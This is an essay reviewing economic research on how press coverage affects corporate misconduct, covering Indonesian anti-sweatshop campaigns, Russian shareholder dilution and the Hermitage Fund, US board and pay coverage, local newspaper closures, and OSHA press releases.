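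A business customer usually cannot leave as fast as a shopper. It may have signed a contract for several years, trained its staff on the product and built its own systems around it. Replacing a supplier of brakes or payment software also means testing the new supplier's product. Q and S are both large in the condition for leaving.

Business customers can often demand changes without switching suppliers, by making further orders depend on what their inspectors find. They also have a legal reason to care when a supplier's failure could make them liable to their own customers. Unlike 10,000 separate shoppers, a single buyer that accounts for 30 percent of a factory's revenue can get a meeting with the owner.

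In *Does Compliance Pay*, Distelhorst and Locke tested whether importers reward better conduct. They tracked orders at more than 2,000 factories in 36 countries, comparing changes at factories that began to meet the importers' social standards with changes at those that did not. Meeting the standards was associated with an average 4 percent increase in annual purchasing, with a margin of error from 1 to 7 percent. Most of the increase came from the clothing industry, which anti-sweatshop campaigners had targeted for years.

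For a factory with $10 million in orders, 4 percent is $400,000 of extra revenue. If a tenth of that is profit, the factory earns an extra $40,000 a year, which may not pay for higher wages or safer machines. The factories that met the standards may also have improved their management in other ways that buyers valued. Still, the gains were concentrated in clothing, which suggests that importers care more about how a supplier treats its workers when their own brands have been in the news over working conditions.

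### Anti-sweatshop campaigns in Indonesia

In the 1990s, activists and reporters exposed low pay and bad conditions in the factories that supplied Nike and other Western brands. The number of articles in major newspapers about sweatshops and child labour more than tripled between 1990 and 1996. The workers were not Nike's customers, so they could benefit only if the brands feared for their image and made their suppliers change.

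Harrison and Scorse (2004), in *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, measured changes in wages and jobs in Indonesia. They had to separate the effects of the campaigns from those of a US threat to withdraw Indonesia's special tariff privileges over workers' rights. The Indonesian government responded to the threat by doubling the minimum wage, adjusted for inflation.

The minimum wage applied to all manufacturing, but the activists focused on textiles, footwear and clothing. Harrison and Scorse therefore compared foreign-owned and exporting factories in these three industries with those in other industries, before and after the campaigns began.

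Real wages for unskilled workers rose by 10 to 20 percent more in the targeted industries than in others. The higher minimum wage raised unskilled wages by about 25 percent on its own, and by as much as 50 percent at factories that were also targeted.

Many factories ignored the minimum wage, so Harrison and Scorse began with a model of when an employer obeys it. The employer pays less than the minimum if

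(1 − μ) × G > μ × F

where μ is the chance of getting caught, G is the extra profit from underpaying, and F is the penalty. An employer who gets caught has to pay the minimum wage as well as the penalty, so it keeps G only if it escapes. With G at $1 million, F at $2 million and μ at 0.3, the employer expects to keep $700,000 and pay $600,000 in penalties, and it underpays. If μ rises to 0.35, the figures become $650,000 and $700,000, and it obeys. Harrison and Scorse describe the threat of a negative publicity campaign in the same terms. Such a campaign can raise the chance of getting caught and add lost reputation to the penalty.

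The campaigns had no significant negative effect on employment, whereas the higher minimum wage reduced unskilled employment by as much as 10 percentage points. Targeted factories were more likely to close, but those that survived hired enough workers to make up for the lost jobs.

*Improving the conditions of workers?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2005) called the campaigns a "win-win". The version published in a leading economics journal, *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010), was more reserved. It again found large wage increases and no significant effect on employment, but also less investment, lower profits and a higher chance of closure for smaller factories.

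Demand for Indonesian shoes and clothes was growing, which probably made it easier for factories to raise wages without cutting jobs. The same campaign in a shrinking industry could have ended worse for workers. Harrison and Scorse controlled for changes in output, but they could not compare Indonesia with a country where the industry was growing and nobody campaigned. Stable total employment is also weak evidence of how workers at the closed factories fared, since the remaining factories may have hired other people. And if some brands moved their orders to countries that reporters visited less often, part of the harm moved too, just as revenue from scam advertisements moved elsewhere when Taiwan threatened Meta with fines.

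## What exposed companies do

Indonesian factories raised wages when the brands they supplied, such as Nike, feared for their image. A few years later, an investor in Moscow tried to create the same fear among the managers of Russia's largest companies. His campaign gave researchers an unusually good chance to test whether press coverage leads companies to undo misconduct.

### Violations of shareholders' rights in Russia

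After Russia defaulted on its debt in 1998, insiders at many companies began taking wealth from outside shareholders. One common method was to issue new shares to themselves at a very low price. If insiders double the number of shares and keep all the new ones, outsiders who owned 10 percent of the company are left with 5 percent. Other companies stopped shareholders from voting. On the day of a shareholders' meeting in 1999, the oil company Tomskneft moved the meeting to a distant place that most shareholders could not reach in time. Those who attended approved a share issue that diluted everyone else.

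Russian courts were easy to corrupt, so shareholders could rarely get such decisions overturned by suing. This makes the effect of press coverage easier to isolate, because where courts work well it is hard to tell whether a company backed down because of a newspaper or a judge.

Dyck and colleagues found their cases in a weekly bulletin by Troika Dialog, a Russian investment bank, which listed corporate decisions that could hurt outside shareholders. They counted 480 events in the issues from December 1998 to July 2002, then removed updates on earlier events, minor matters such as late accounts, government decisions and cases they could not clear up. This left 98 violations. They counted the articles about each one in the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal from one month before the announcement to two months after it. They then followed the case in the press for a year and scored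 the outcome. A case scored 0 if the company went ahead, 1 if shareholders got part of what they wanted, and 2 if the company abandoned or substantially changed its decision, or changed its management or rules so that it was unlikely to try again.

| | Violations | Fully or partly reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the Financial Times or the Wall Street Journal | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| Covered by neither | 81 | 18 (22%) |

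The difference remained after accounting for the company's size, industry and foreign ownership, and the type and severity of the violation. Each additional article raised the estimated chance of a full reversal by 5 percentage points.

Articles in Russian made no measurable difference, even those in Vedomosti, which the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal published jointly and which was presumably about as credible as those papers. Vedomosti reached Russian businesspeople and politicians but not foreign investors, so the effect of a story seems to depend more on who reads it than on whether readers trust it.

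The researchers learned the outcomes from the bulletin and the press, so they would have had trouble finding out if a company quietly dropped a plan that nobody had written about. The 22 percent may therefore be too low. A score of 1 could also reflect fairly little change. For example, Sberbank, a large Russian bank, issued its new shares as planned, but the minority shareholders got a seat on the board, and a later law limited such issues.

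Coverage often had no effect on what companies did. The two foreign newspapers published eight articles about a share swap at the mining company Norilsk Nickel and five about another at the oil company Surgutneftegaz, but both swaps went through.

### How the Hermitage fund got its stories published

The researchers relied on Bill Browder's Hermitage Fund to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the misconduct's severity. Chicago Booth describes the fund as the largest foreign investor in Russian shares.

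Browder's best-known target was the gas company Gazprom. His head of research bought Moscow's company registration database from a street hawker and combined it with records from the securities regulator to work out who owned the firms receiving Gazprom's assets. The fund put the results into a 41-page presentation for foreign reporters. On 25 October 2000, the Financial Times reported that people close to Gazprom's senior managers, including several of their children, owned more than half of a pipeline builder to which Gazprom had awarded large contracts. Within three days, the regulator asked Gazprom for an explanation.

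Browder had learned that if he gave reporters the whole story, they might check it for weeks or ignore it. So he began giving one reporter a small part of it and warning that a competitor would get it in three days. Dyck told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, that this put pressure on journalists who would have liked to check the facts more fully. Browder replied that the reporters were extremely rigorous and knew he stood to gain.

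The fund also filed lawsuits. Browder said it lost 31 of 32, but that newspapers printed about 50 times as many words when a case began as when a court dismissed it. Russian tycoons often sued journalists in London over bad press, but reporters could repeat a lawsuit's allegations without risking a libel suit.

The potential return on this work was high. The average violation could have wiped out 57 percent of the value of outside shareholders' stakes. Using this and the 5-point effect, the researchers valued one more article in either newspaper at $40.4 million, which implies shareholdings worth about $1.4 billion (0.05 × 0.57 × $1.4 billion is roughly $40 million). An article would be worth much less for a typical Russian company than for Gazprom.

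### Testing the instrument

Hermitage had a reason to brief reporters only about companies it owned shares in, so Dyck and colleagues used the fund's portfolio at the end of 1998 as their instrument for press coverage. The fund had chosen those shares before most of the violations and before it began using the press as a strategy. Zingales told Chicago Booth that this made the portfolio close to a random sample of companies.

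Chicago Booth's account compares two companies that tried to dilute their shareholders in 1998. Hermitage owned a significant stake in Sidanco, an oil and gas group, and none in MGTS, Moscow's telephone company. Leading international publications printed 14 articles about Sidanco's plan and three about MGTS's. Sidanco's dilution was reversed, while MGTS's was soon approved. This is weak evidence that press coverage changed the outcome, since it comes from only two companies, which also differ in other ways.

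In the full analysis, the researchers first estimated how much more coverage a violation received when the fund had invested more of its money in the company. They then tested whether this additional coverage, which the severity of the violation should not explain, was associated with more reversals. It was, and the estimated effect was about twice as large as in the simpler analysis.

The estimated effect of coverage depends on whether the fund also influenced outcomes in other ways. Companies in which the fund had a stake fully or partly reversed 45 percent of their violations, and other companies reversed 24 percent, a gap of 21 points. In a simplified example, suppose the foreign newspapers covered 40 percent of violations at the fund's companies and 10 percent of the others, a gap of 30 points. If the fund influenced outcomes only through coverage, coverage raised the chance of a reversal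 by 21 ÷ 30, or 70 percentage points. But if the fund's other activities would have produced 9 of the 21 points, the effect of coverage falls to 12 ÷ 30, or 40 points.

Hermitage had ways to influence companies other than press coverage. At Gazprom it collected the votes of other shareholders to reach the 10 percent needed to demand an independent audit. It also dealt directly with the head of the securities regulator. According to Browder, the official asked him several times to raise particular points in the press because the official did not want to be seen attacking first. Coverage mattered in both cases, but so did the fund's private work. The fund's lawsuits complicate the analysis less, because it lost nearly all of them and they probably worked mostly by generating news.

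The result also depends heavily on a few large companies. Gazprom accounts for 3 of the 98 violations but 23 of the 70 articles, and it was Hermitage's largest investment in the sample. Government officials sat on its board, so politicians could intervene there more easily than at a private factory. The researchers controlled for company size and for how often the foreign press had written about each company in early 1998, but these controls cannot do much with so few companies like Gazprom.

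Finally, the link between the portfolio and coverage was weak. The published coefficient and standard error imply an F-statistic of about 4 for this first step, while a common rule of thumb requires at least 10. Estimates based on such a weak instrument are unreliable. Even by the conventional margin of error, the effect could be anywhere from almost zero to about twice the estimate.

The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that foreign coverage helped reverse some violations, but not a reliable estimate of how many. Dyck and colleagues warn against applying their figures elsewhere. Russian companies were desperate to return to foreign capital markets after the default, and their managers had little experience with foreign reporters, whereas a company with a good public relations department would have fought back.

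### Regulators or reputation

The researchers also identified who brought about each of the 28 full or partial reversals. A regulator or court was mainly responsible for 36 percent and a politician for 14 percent. In 29 percent the company gave in to opponents such as a large lender, and in the other 21 percent it changed course on its own. They conclude that coverage worked mainly by making misconduct more damaging to reputations, including those of officials who would look weak if they did nothing.

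But 18 of the 28 reversals received no coverage in either foreign newspaper, so we can learn little from the percentages about how that coverage worked. Of the ten reversals that followed coverage, the researchers attribute three to regulators or courts, three to politicians, one to opposition and three to the company alone. With only ten cases, this split could easily be due to chance, but it suggests that coverage often led to a reversal only when someone with legal authority acted on it.

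Officials had reason to respond to newspapers that few Russian voters read, because Russia needed foreign aid and investment and President Vladimir Putin cared how Western governments saw him. Dyck told Knowledge at Wharton that when BusinessWeek called Gazprom "Russia's Enron", someone apparently brought the article to a board meeting and said that this could not go on. Coverage could also help politicians do what they already wanted. At the electricity company UES, Western criticism of the chairman, a political rival of Putin's, gave Putin an opportunity to reduce the chairman's power.

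In January 2000 the Russian regulator suspended Tomskneft's share issue, which readers in London and New York had no power to overturn themselves.

### Boards, acquisitions and pay

Managers at American companies have more ways to defend themselves, and shareholders have more ways to complain. Studies of these companies conflict on whether bad press changes what managers do.

BusinessWeek used to publish lists of the worst boards of directors in the United States. Joe, Louis and Robinson (2009), in *Managers’ and Investors’ Responses to Media Exposure of Board Ineffectiveness*, studied the companies on them. Of the 50 companies listed in 1996, 1997 and 2000, 34 (68 percent) took visible steps to improve their governance, according to Talking Biz News. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many similar companies that weren't on the lists did the same.

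Shareholders of the listed companies gained from the exposure. Individual investors tended to react badly to it, while investment firms behaved as if they expected the companies to reform. These gains differ from the large losses that follow news of fraud, probably because professional investors already knew that these companies had poor boards. They learned from the list that the boards were now under pressure to improve.

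A list published by investors seems to have had a different effect. In *Under the Spotlight*, Ward, Brown and Graffin (2009) compared 93 companies that the Council of Institutional Investors had named as poor performers between 2000 and 2005 with 96 others whose shares had also done badly. Institutional investors responded to the list by reducing their holdings. These investors may have been less hopeful about reform, or companies may have needed more than a new board to recover.

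Acquisitions are easier to study because a chief executive either completes a deal or drops it. Liu and McConnell (2015) summarise their research on 636 attempted acquisitions by American public companies between 1990 and 2010. Each deal was worth at least $100 million, and the buyer's share price fell when the deal was announced, a sign that investors thought it was a mistake.

Suppose a chief executive owns 1 percent of a $10 billion company whose shares fall by 3 percent when it announces a deal. Shareholders lose $300 million, including $3 million lost by the chief executive, who can hope to recover it by abandoning the deal. Press coverage also damages the chief executive's reputation. Liu and McConnell predicted and found that chief executives were more likely to abandon a deal when they had lost more on their own shares, and that coverage of a bad deal added to the pressure. Some of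 the apparent effect of coverage may come from opposition to the deal, since reporters write more about deals that shareholders or competitors are already fighting.

Chief executives' pay responded much less. In *The Power of the Pen and Executive Compensation*, Core, Guay and Larcker examined more than 11,000 press articles about executive pay from 1994 to 2002. They separated total pay from excess pay, the part that factors such as company size and industry do not explain. Reporters chose their targets fairly well, because negative coverage was more closely related to excess pay than to total pay. Reporters were also more critical of executives who had cashed in more share options, which can produce a startling figure in a single year even if the options took many years to earn.

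Core and colleagues found little evidence that companies cut excess pay or replaced the chief executive in response to negative coverage. Larcker said in Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Excessive Executive Pay Makes Headlines, But So What?* that the articles seemed to be "largely 'fun' reading with no impact".

To judge whether press criticism lowers executives' pay, researchers need to compare criticised executives with equally well-paid ones whom the press ignored, because unusually high pay usually falls back even without criticism. If a chief executive makes $30 million in one year, $20 million of it from options, and $10 million the next, a simple before-and-after comparison could mistakenly credit a newspaper that criticised the first figure with cutting the pay by two-thirds.

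These studies measure different things, but the person who had to make the change also faced a different cost in each.

| What the press exposed | Who could change it | What the change cost that person |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution of Russian shareholders | Insiders, regulators or politicians | A large gain for insiders, but little for officials |
| Ineffective boards | Directors and the chief executive | Little, if the new directors were friendly |
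| Unpopular acquisitions | The chief executive | The deal, but giving it up could restore some personal wealth |
| Excess pay | Directors, whom the chief executive often helped choose | A conflict with the chief executive |

To cut a chief executive's pay, directors must confront a powerful colleague over a sum that barely affects the share price. If a company worth $10 billion reduces its chief executive's pay by $5 million a year, shareholders save 0.05 percent of the company's value annually. Few would sell their shares over that, so directors have little to fear from ignoring the press. Richard Grasso lost his job at the New York Stock Exchange over his pay, but unlike most chief executives, he also helped regulate the market.

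People also disagree about whether high pay is wrong. In a summary of the Russian research, Dyck and colleagues argue that coverage works only when conduct breaks norms that a society widely accepts. Kim's *Cross-Country Variation in the Effectiveness of the Media's Corporate Governance Role* supports this with evidence from several countries. News coverage made companies more likely to abandon value-destroying acquisitions where people trusted one another more or cared more about shareholders' wealth. Press freedom made no direct difference. A free press can report that a deal will cost shareholders money, but managers have less reason to be embarrassed if the people around them don't mind.

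### Changing how the company looks

Companies that reform their boards have many opportunities for appearance management, which means looking better without changing the conduct that people criticised. The companies on BusinessWeek's lists, for example, could satisfy their critics without giving managers a stricter board.

Reporters and investors usually judge a board's independence by counting the directors who have no job at the company and no business with it. A chief executive can raise that number by appointing friends. If a ten-member board with five independent directors replaces three company managers with the chief executive's friends, it goes from 50 to 80 percent independent on paper, but it may question the chief executive no more than before.

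*Watchdog or lapdog?*, a study of American-style board reform, found that companies often received more favourable press coverage after making largely symbolic improvements in board independence that protected their managers' interests. The study also examined how favourable coverage affects chief executives' job security and pay. If it improves either, chief executives would have a personal reason to prefer such reforms.

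This weakens the finding that 68 percent of the companies with the worst boards improved their governance, because an observer can see new directors but not whether they ask difficult questions. Friendly appointments could also falsely reassure investors, if they count independent directors in the same way as reporters do. Carberry and colleagues found that independent boards limited the fall in the share price when newspapers blamed the company itself.

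Research in Canada shows that such reforms can spread to companies the press has not covered. INSEAD Knowledge's *Boards Under Influence* describes a study that compared listed companies' governance rankings with their coverage in the country's two main business newspapers from 2004 to 2009. Companies without coverage changed as much as covered companies if the two shared directors, so a simple comparison of the two groups would understate the effect of coverage. Favourable coverage also encouraged change. Directors may have brought good ideas from one board to another or learned which practices improve a ranking, and a ranking based on formal practices would rise in either case.

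Sometimes improving a company's image and improving its conduct go together. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who ran the oil company Yukos, once avoided reporters. In 1999, when American officials were investigating reports that Russian companies had laundered money through the Bank of New York, Yukos hired a Western public relations agency and began answering its critics. The Western press later praised the company as a model of financial transparency. Khodorkovsky said he needed access to cheap capital, which required openness, so he had a reason to publish better accounts as well as improve the company's image.

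### Three ways a response can miss its aim

A company can stop what the press exposed and still leave most of the harm in place, most simply by correcting only the reported case. Meta made an even narrower correction when it deleted only part of its chatbot rules. At Gazprom, the articles of October 2000 concerned contracts and assets that went to managers' relatives and associates. By May 2001 the company was in the Russian sample again, this time for restricting minority shareholders' rights. It removed the restriction after the government replaced the chief executive. These cases show that companies can make narrow corrections, but not how often they do.

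A company can also hide misconduct instead of stopping it. In the first cost example, a company gave up misconduct worth $50 million because a fully informed audience raised the expected cost to $60 million. If it could halve the chance of discovery by moving the activity to a subsidiary that reporters rarely visit, the expected cost would fall to $30 million, and the misconduct would be profitable as long as the move cost less than $20 million. More coverage increases the incentive to hide misconduct as well as the incentive to behave honestly.

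The clearest evidence for this comes from Meta. Its revenue from scam advertisements moved from Taiwan to other countries, and in Japan its staff made such ads harder for regulators to find. The evidence from the sweatshop campaigns is much weaker because Harrison and Scorse measured wages only in Indonesia.

The third possibility is that companies disclose less, which gives reporters less to work with. Russian companies went further and pressured the people who published information about them. Troika Dialog closed its bulletin in July 2002 after clients who disliked the publicity lobbied heavily against it. By late 2006 Gazprom owned the country's largest private television station and the newspaper Izvestia, and had just bought Komsomolskaya Pravda, the best-read newspaper in Russia, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Gazprom may have had political or commercial motives for these purchases,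 but they gave it influence over much of the coverage it received.

Neither example shows an exposed company publishing less about itself. Such a cutback would be hard to measure, because researchers would have to know what the company had stopped disclosing. It matters more where the law requires little disclosure. A listed company has to publish accounts even after a scandal over them, while a company that voluntarily reports accidents or factory inspections can stop.

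### Telling a correction from an improved appearance

One way to judge a company's response to exposure is by how much it cost the company. In 1999 Yukos wanted to swap its own shares for those of minority shareholders in a subsidiary, Yuganskneftegaz, on terms they considered unfair. The regulator stopped trading in Yukos shares on one exchange, and Yukos eventually doubled the swap ratio. Unlike hiring a public relations agency, this transferred wealth to the shareholders who had complained.

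How much a company spends or gives up can be a misleading sign of whether it has corrected its misconduct. An expensive charity campaign does nothing for the people the company harmed. A correction can help them even when the company gives up little, as when OpenAI stopped threatening former employees' equity. The test is therefore whether the company gave up what it had gained from the misconduct, even if that was not much.

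A second test is whether someone outside the company can check the change. The inspector needs access to the conduct, freedom to choose what to examine and income the company does not control. Gazprom's shareholders demanded an independent audit of its dealings with related companies because they could not have learned from a new board rule alone whether the dealings had stopped. An outside check is of little use if it examines the wrong thing. For example, anyone can confirm that eight of ten directors are formally independent, but this reveals little about how closely they supervise the chief executive.

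The third test is whether the change lasts after the coverage ends. A factory can cut its emissions by 12 percent in the year of a scandal and return to its old level two years later. Researchers therefore need to follow the exposed factories and comparable ones for several years.

Dyck and colleagues scored most outcomes over one year, which is too short for this test, but they also counted new violations over the whole period. Among the companies that Hermitage had owned at the end of 1998, the share committing a violation fell from about 15 percent in the first half of 1999 to zero by the end of the sample. Among other companies, it fell from 4 percent to less than 1 percent. The steeper fall at the fund's companies is consistent with a lasting effect of coverage, though companies with an unusually high rate in one period tend to improve anyway. The count ends with the sample because the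 bulletin that recorded the violations closed.

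## Whether the prospect of coverage prevents misconduct

Deterrence is harder to observe than correction because researchers can't count misconduct that never happened, and because the prospect of coverage can also deter the unexposed companies they use for comparison. A better test compares places where the risk of exposure changed with places where it didn't, provided the change was unrelated to how companies there behaved. Local newspaper closures come close to meeting this condition.

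### When a local newspaper closes

*When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) studies nearby factories, shops, warehouses and mines after 33 American daily newspapers closed between 2003 and 2015, affecting 45 counties. After a closure, a facility is less likely to be in the news, whether or not the paper had mentioned it before.

Heese was sceptical that local papers made much difference. He told Good Jobs First, a non-profit that tracks corporate penalties, that these papers depend on advertising from local companies, their readers work at those companies, and they often lack the resources for long investigations. Some papers still exposed misconduct. For example, the Rocky Mountain News in Denver, which closed in 2009, reported on fraud at Qwest, a listed company headquartered there, a year before the SEC took action.

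The researchers took their data from Violation Tracker, a Good Jobs First database of penalties of at least $5,000 imposed by 44 federal agencies. Their sample contains 26,450 violations between 2000 and 2017, at 10,647 plants belonging to 1,383 listed companies. More than half were breaches of workplace safety rules. The rest included pollution, unpaid wages and fraud against the government.

One study compared violations and penalties at plants near a closed newspaper in the three years before and after the closure. It then subtracted the change over the same period at plants in counties of the same state that had lost no newspaper. Closures increased violations by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent.

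Heese and colleagues interpret the gap between these two figures as a sign that violations became more serious, but it may only reflect how they measured each outcome. For each plant and year, they used the natural logarithm of one plus the number of violations and the natural logarithm of one plus the penalties in dollars. Most plants had no violations or penalties in most years.

The first measure rises by 0.69 when a plant goes from no violations to one. Its estimated average rise was 0.0106, equivalent to about 1.5 more plants in every 100 having a violation each year. The second measure rises by 9.6 when a plant goes from no penalty to a typical one of $15,000. Its estimated average rise was 0.152, equivalent to about 1.6 more plants in every 100 receiving such a penalty each year.

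The two percentages could therefore describe the same change. Regulators penalised between 5 and 10 of every 100 plants in the sample in an ordinary year, so another 1.5 would be an increase of roughly 15 to 30 percent. This conversion is rough because some plants had several violations in a year. But it suggests that the 1.1 percent figure makes the effect look much smaller than it was, and that the 15.2 percent figure is weak evidence of more serious violations.

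### Whether local decline is the real cause

A weakening local economy could explain the result, as in the research on municipal borrowing, because a plant that is losing money may spend less on safety. Heese and colleagues controlled for local unemployment and workforce size, but these measures might not fully reflect an economic decline.

The study's most convincing evidence compares plants in the same county. After a newspaper closed, violations rose mainly at plants whose parent companies were large or often appeared in local newspapers. The estimated effect was close to zero at plants of less visible companies. A weak local economy should have affected both kinds of plant, but losing a newspaper matters more to companies that reporters used to write about.

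The estimated effect on penalties was about three times the average in counties with only one local newspaper. In counties with more, it was too small to distinguish from chance, presumably because the remaining papers could still report on the same plants.

The timing is also consistent with the closures causing the increase. In the years before a newspaper closed, nearby plants had no more violations than other plants, whereas a slow local decline would probably have begun to raise violations by then. When the researchers replaced the real closure dates with random ones, the increase disappeared. The result also held when they compared plants of the same company in the same year, so a change of policy at headquarters can't explain it.

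One of the tests by Heese and colleagues is much weaker. It uses the arrival of Craigslist, a classified advertising website, as an instrument for newspaper closures. Craigslist took advertising income from newspapers and had no obvious effect on safety at a nearby refinery. But its arrival raised the chance of a closure by less than half a percentage point, and the implied F-statistic is about 3.4, even lower than in the Russian study. Taken literally, the resulting estimate would mean that a closure multiplies a plant's penalties by about a trillion, so the case for ruling out local decline as the explanation has to rest on the other tests.

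### Recorded violations and actual ones

Violation Tracker records only the misconduct that regulators catch. Regulators get some of their leads from the press, so they may catch a smaller share of misconduct after a newspaper closes. The records would then understate the increase in misconduct.

Suppose the plants in a county commit 100 violations a year and regulators discover 20 percent of them, so the database shows 20. After the newspaper closes, the plants commit 130 violations a year, but regulators discover only 17 percent, so the database shows 22. Recorded violations have risen by about 10 percent, a third of the 30 percent rise in actual violations.

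Recorded violations could also rise without any increase in misconduct if regulators inspected more plants to make up for the missing newspaper. Heese and colleagues checked for this and found no significant change in inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, after newspapers closed. Inspectors may still have found fewer violations on each visit if they had fewer tips about where to look.

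Plants have to report their own toxic emissions, so emissions data provide a check that doesn't depend on regulators catching anyone. At the 862 plants in the sample that reported them, emissions rose by about 18.3 percent after a newspaper closed. Many such emissions are legal, so the increase is evidence of harm more than of lawbreaking. Some plants may underreport, but that would hide an increase unless they reported more honestly after the closure.

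Heese and colleagues point out that a company with many plants could shift its misconduct to places where newspapers have closed. Violations would then rise there and fall elsewhere, so part of the local increase may not add to the national total.

### Financial advisers and a closed bureau

Financial advisers are usually too obscure for the national press, but a local paper may report that one has cheated elderly clients. FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, already publishes advisers' disciplinary records on a free website, but many clients don't know about it. If local newspapers still affect advisers' behaviour, that suggests publishing information is not enough when few people read it.

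Li, Peng and Zhang (*When Spotlights Fade*, 2025) examined the records of 946,717 advisers around 247 newspaper closures between 2011 and 2017. They defined misconduct as settled customer disputes, dismissals over alleged wrongdoing, and official or court sanctions. After a closure, an adviser was 19.28 percent more likely to commit misconduct, relative to the average rate. If 50 in every 10,000 advisers would normally commit misconduct in a year, about 60 would do so after a closure.

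The increase was larger in counties with more residents who were elderly, belonged to a minority or had less education. Li and colleagues also found that after a newspaper closed, misconduct had less effect on whether advisers left their jobs. This is evidence about how deterrence works, because losing a job is a large part of L for an adviser. A firm may have less reason to dismiss someone whose clients haven't heard about the misconduct.

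These records have the same weakness as Violation Tracker, since clients who don't realise an adviser has cheated them won't complain. Li and colleagues compared types of misconduct, as well as counties where discovery was more or less likely. They concluded that misconduct itself had increased, and they cite a working paper that reached a similar result with only 19 closures.

National newspapers can also affect how local companies behave. In October 2009 the Wall Street Journal announced that it would close its Boston bureau, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *A Bureau Where They Reported Stories to Death* (2009). *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Firm Behavior* found that local companies were more likely to misstate their accounts afterwards. Most of the increase came from material misstatements, those large enough to matter to investors.

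The same study examined the opening of a New York Times bureau in Nashville in 2020. Local companies then made fewer misstatements, but the decline was in immaterial errors. The study suggests that companies made minor changes to placate a general newspaper, while the Journal's business reporters had deterred serious misreporting. But this comparison relies on only one bureau in each city. The Boston bureau closed after a financial crisis and the Nashville bureau opened during a pandemic, so other changes in either city could have affected companies' accounting.

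People can also learn about misconduct without a newspaper. In *The Crisis in Local Newspapers and Organizational Wrongdoing*, Choi and Valente (2023) found that the decline of local newspapers in American metropolitan areas between 2007 and 2015 increased wrongdoing by organisations, but that strong social ties in a community partly offset this effect. Where many people know one another, a worker's story about a dangerous machine may still reach much of the audience, so c falls less when the newspaper closes.

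### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

A change at OSHA in 2009 made it possible to test how companies behave when the risk of exposure rises, rather than falls as it does when newspapers close.

OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1 percent of workplaces a year, so most managers have little reason to expect an inspector. From May 2009, OSHA's regional offices followed a common policy of issuing a press release when an inspection led to penalties above a cut-off of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications.

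In April 2009, for example, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275. The plant was in a region that already used the $40,000 cut-off. In its press release, OSHA described missing guardrails and improper wiring, and suggested that the plant had not made safety part of its culture. The Gainesville Times ran the story the same day.

In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used OSHA's penalty cut-off for press releases to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of severity. A plant with a $41,000 penalty has probably behaved much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first is likely to be the subject of a press release. If other plants near the first improve more than those near the second, publicity is the likely reason. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, would fail if companies could arrange to stay just below the cut-off, but OSHA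 had announced the rule only to its own staff.

Johnson looked mainly at other plants in the same industry within 5 kilometres of the plant named in a press release, because their managers were likely to see the story and wonder whether they would be next. In his 2017 working paper, he estimates that a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at these plants, a 73 percent fall from about 2.3 to 0.6. Inspections prompted by serious accidents also fell, which suggests that the plants became safer and did not just prepare better for inspectors. The effect extended to plants up to 50 kilometres (31 miles) away, though it was weaker there, according to *Study*, an article in the construction trade magazine JLC.

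According to the published article, OSHA would have to conduct 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. The working paper's estimate was 40 or more, and such a large revision is a reason to treat 210 as a rough guide. The number depends on how many nearby plants one release influences and how much each of them improves.

The 73 percent figure is also surprisingly large. Johnson cites earlier research in which an OSHA inspection reduced later violations at the inspected plant by 28 to 48 percent. If both estimates are right, reading about a neighbouring plant changes a manager's behaviour more than an inspection does. That is possible, since an inspection may bring no publicity, but the 73 percent estimate is based on plants close to a cut-off, and such estimates can be too high by chance.

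As with car recalls, newspapers could print these stories without investigating, in this case because OSHA had already done so. The effects of publicity and enforcement are hard to separate, because managers also learn from a press release that OSHA is active nearby and which rules it is checking.

### Workers as the audience

Few people buying chicken know which plant it came from, and even fewer would look up the plant's safety record. Workers at the Gainesville plant had a much stronger reason than buyers to care about the story.

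Workers often know less about the dangers of their jobs than their employers do. Johnson cites an experiment in which workers who learned about a hazard wanted higher pay and were more likely to say they would quit. At a plant with 500 workers earning $40,000 each, a 1 percent raise would cost $200,000 a year, five times a $40,000 fine. Managers who would accept the fine might still fix the hazard to avoid a dispute over pay.

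To test whether this mattered, Johnson compared areas with strong and weak labour unions. He measured union strength by the local rate of union membership and by whether the state had a right-to-work law, which prevents unions from requiring the workers they represent to pay fees. On both measures, after a press release, nearby plants improved substantially where unions were strong and did not improve where they were weak. Plants in strongly unionised areas improved even without a union of their own, perhaps because employers there worry that their workers will form one.

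If managers had reacted only to the news that OSHA was active, plants in weakly unionised areas should have improved too. But unions may also make enforcement more likely, since an employee's complaint can bring an inspector and unionised workers have less to fear from complaining. The workers' power to punish their employer may therefore have worked together with the regulator's.

This gives the press release policy two weaknesses, which the American Economic Association noted in its article on the research: unions have lost power, and many local newspapers are struggling or have closed. More than a third of American newspapers have disappeared over two decades, according to PBS's *Dozens of rural newspapers shut down in latest disappearance of local journalism*. Johnson suggested that workers could use social media to publicise bad practices instead, but said its effect was a question for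 future research.

### Newspapers and toxic emissions

Research on pollution suggests that customers play a role as well. Campa (2018), in *Press and leaks*, matched the locations of American newspapers with the Toxics Release Inventory, in which plants report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Between 1996 and 2009, newspapers were more likely to report a plant's emissions if the plant was close to their headquarters. Plants near more newspaper headquarters also polluted less.

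The lower emissions appeared only in industries that make consumer goods, which suggests that managers were worried about customers. Newspapers tend to have their headquarters in towns and cities, where plants may be newer and residents may be quicker to complain, but those factors should have reduced pollution at other plants too. The pattern fits the model in a 2012 version of Campa's paper, in which companies cut emissions in advance because bad publicity could reduce demand.

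Campa searched local newspapers for articles about the 20 largest polluters in each state and found that only 4 percent had any coverage, according to Pacific Standard's *Why the Decline of Newspapers Is Bad for the Environment*. That is about 40 plants out of 1,000. If newspapers caused most of the difference in emissions, they must have done so largely through the possibility of coverage.

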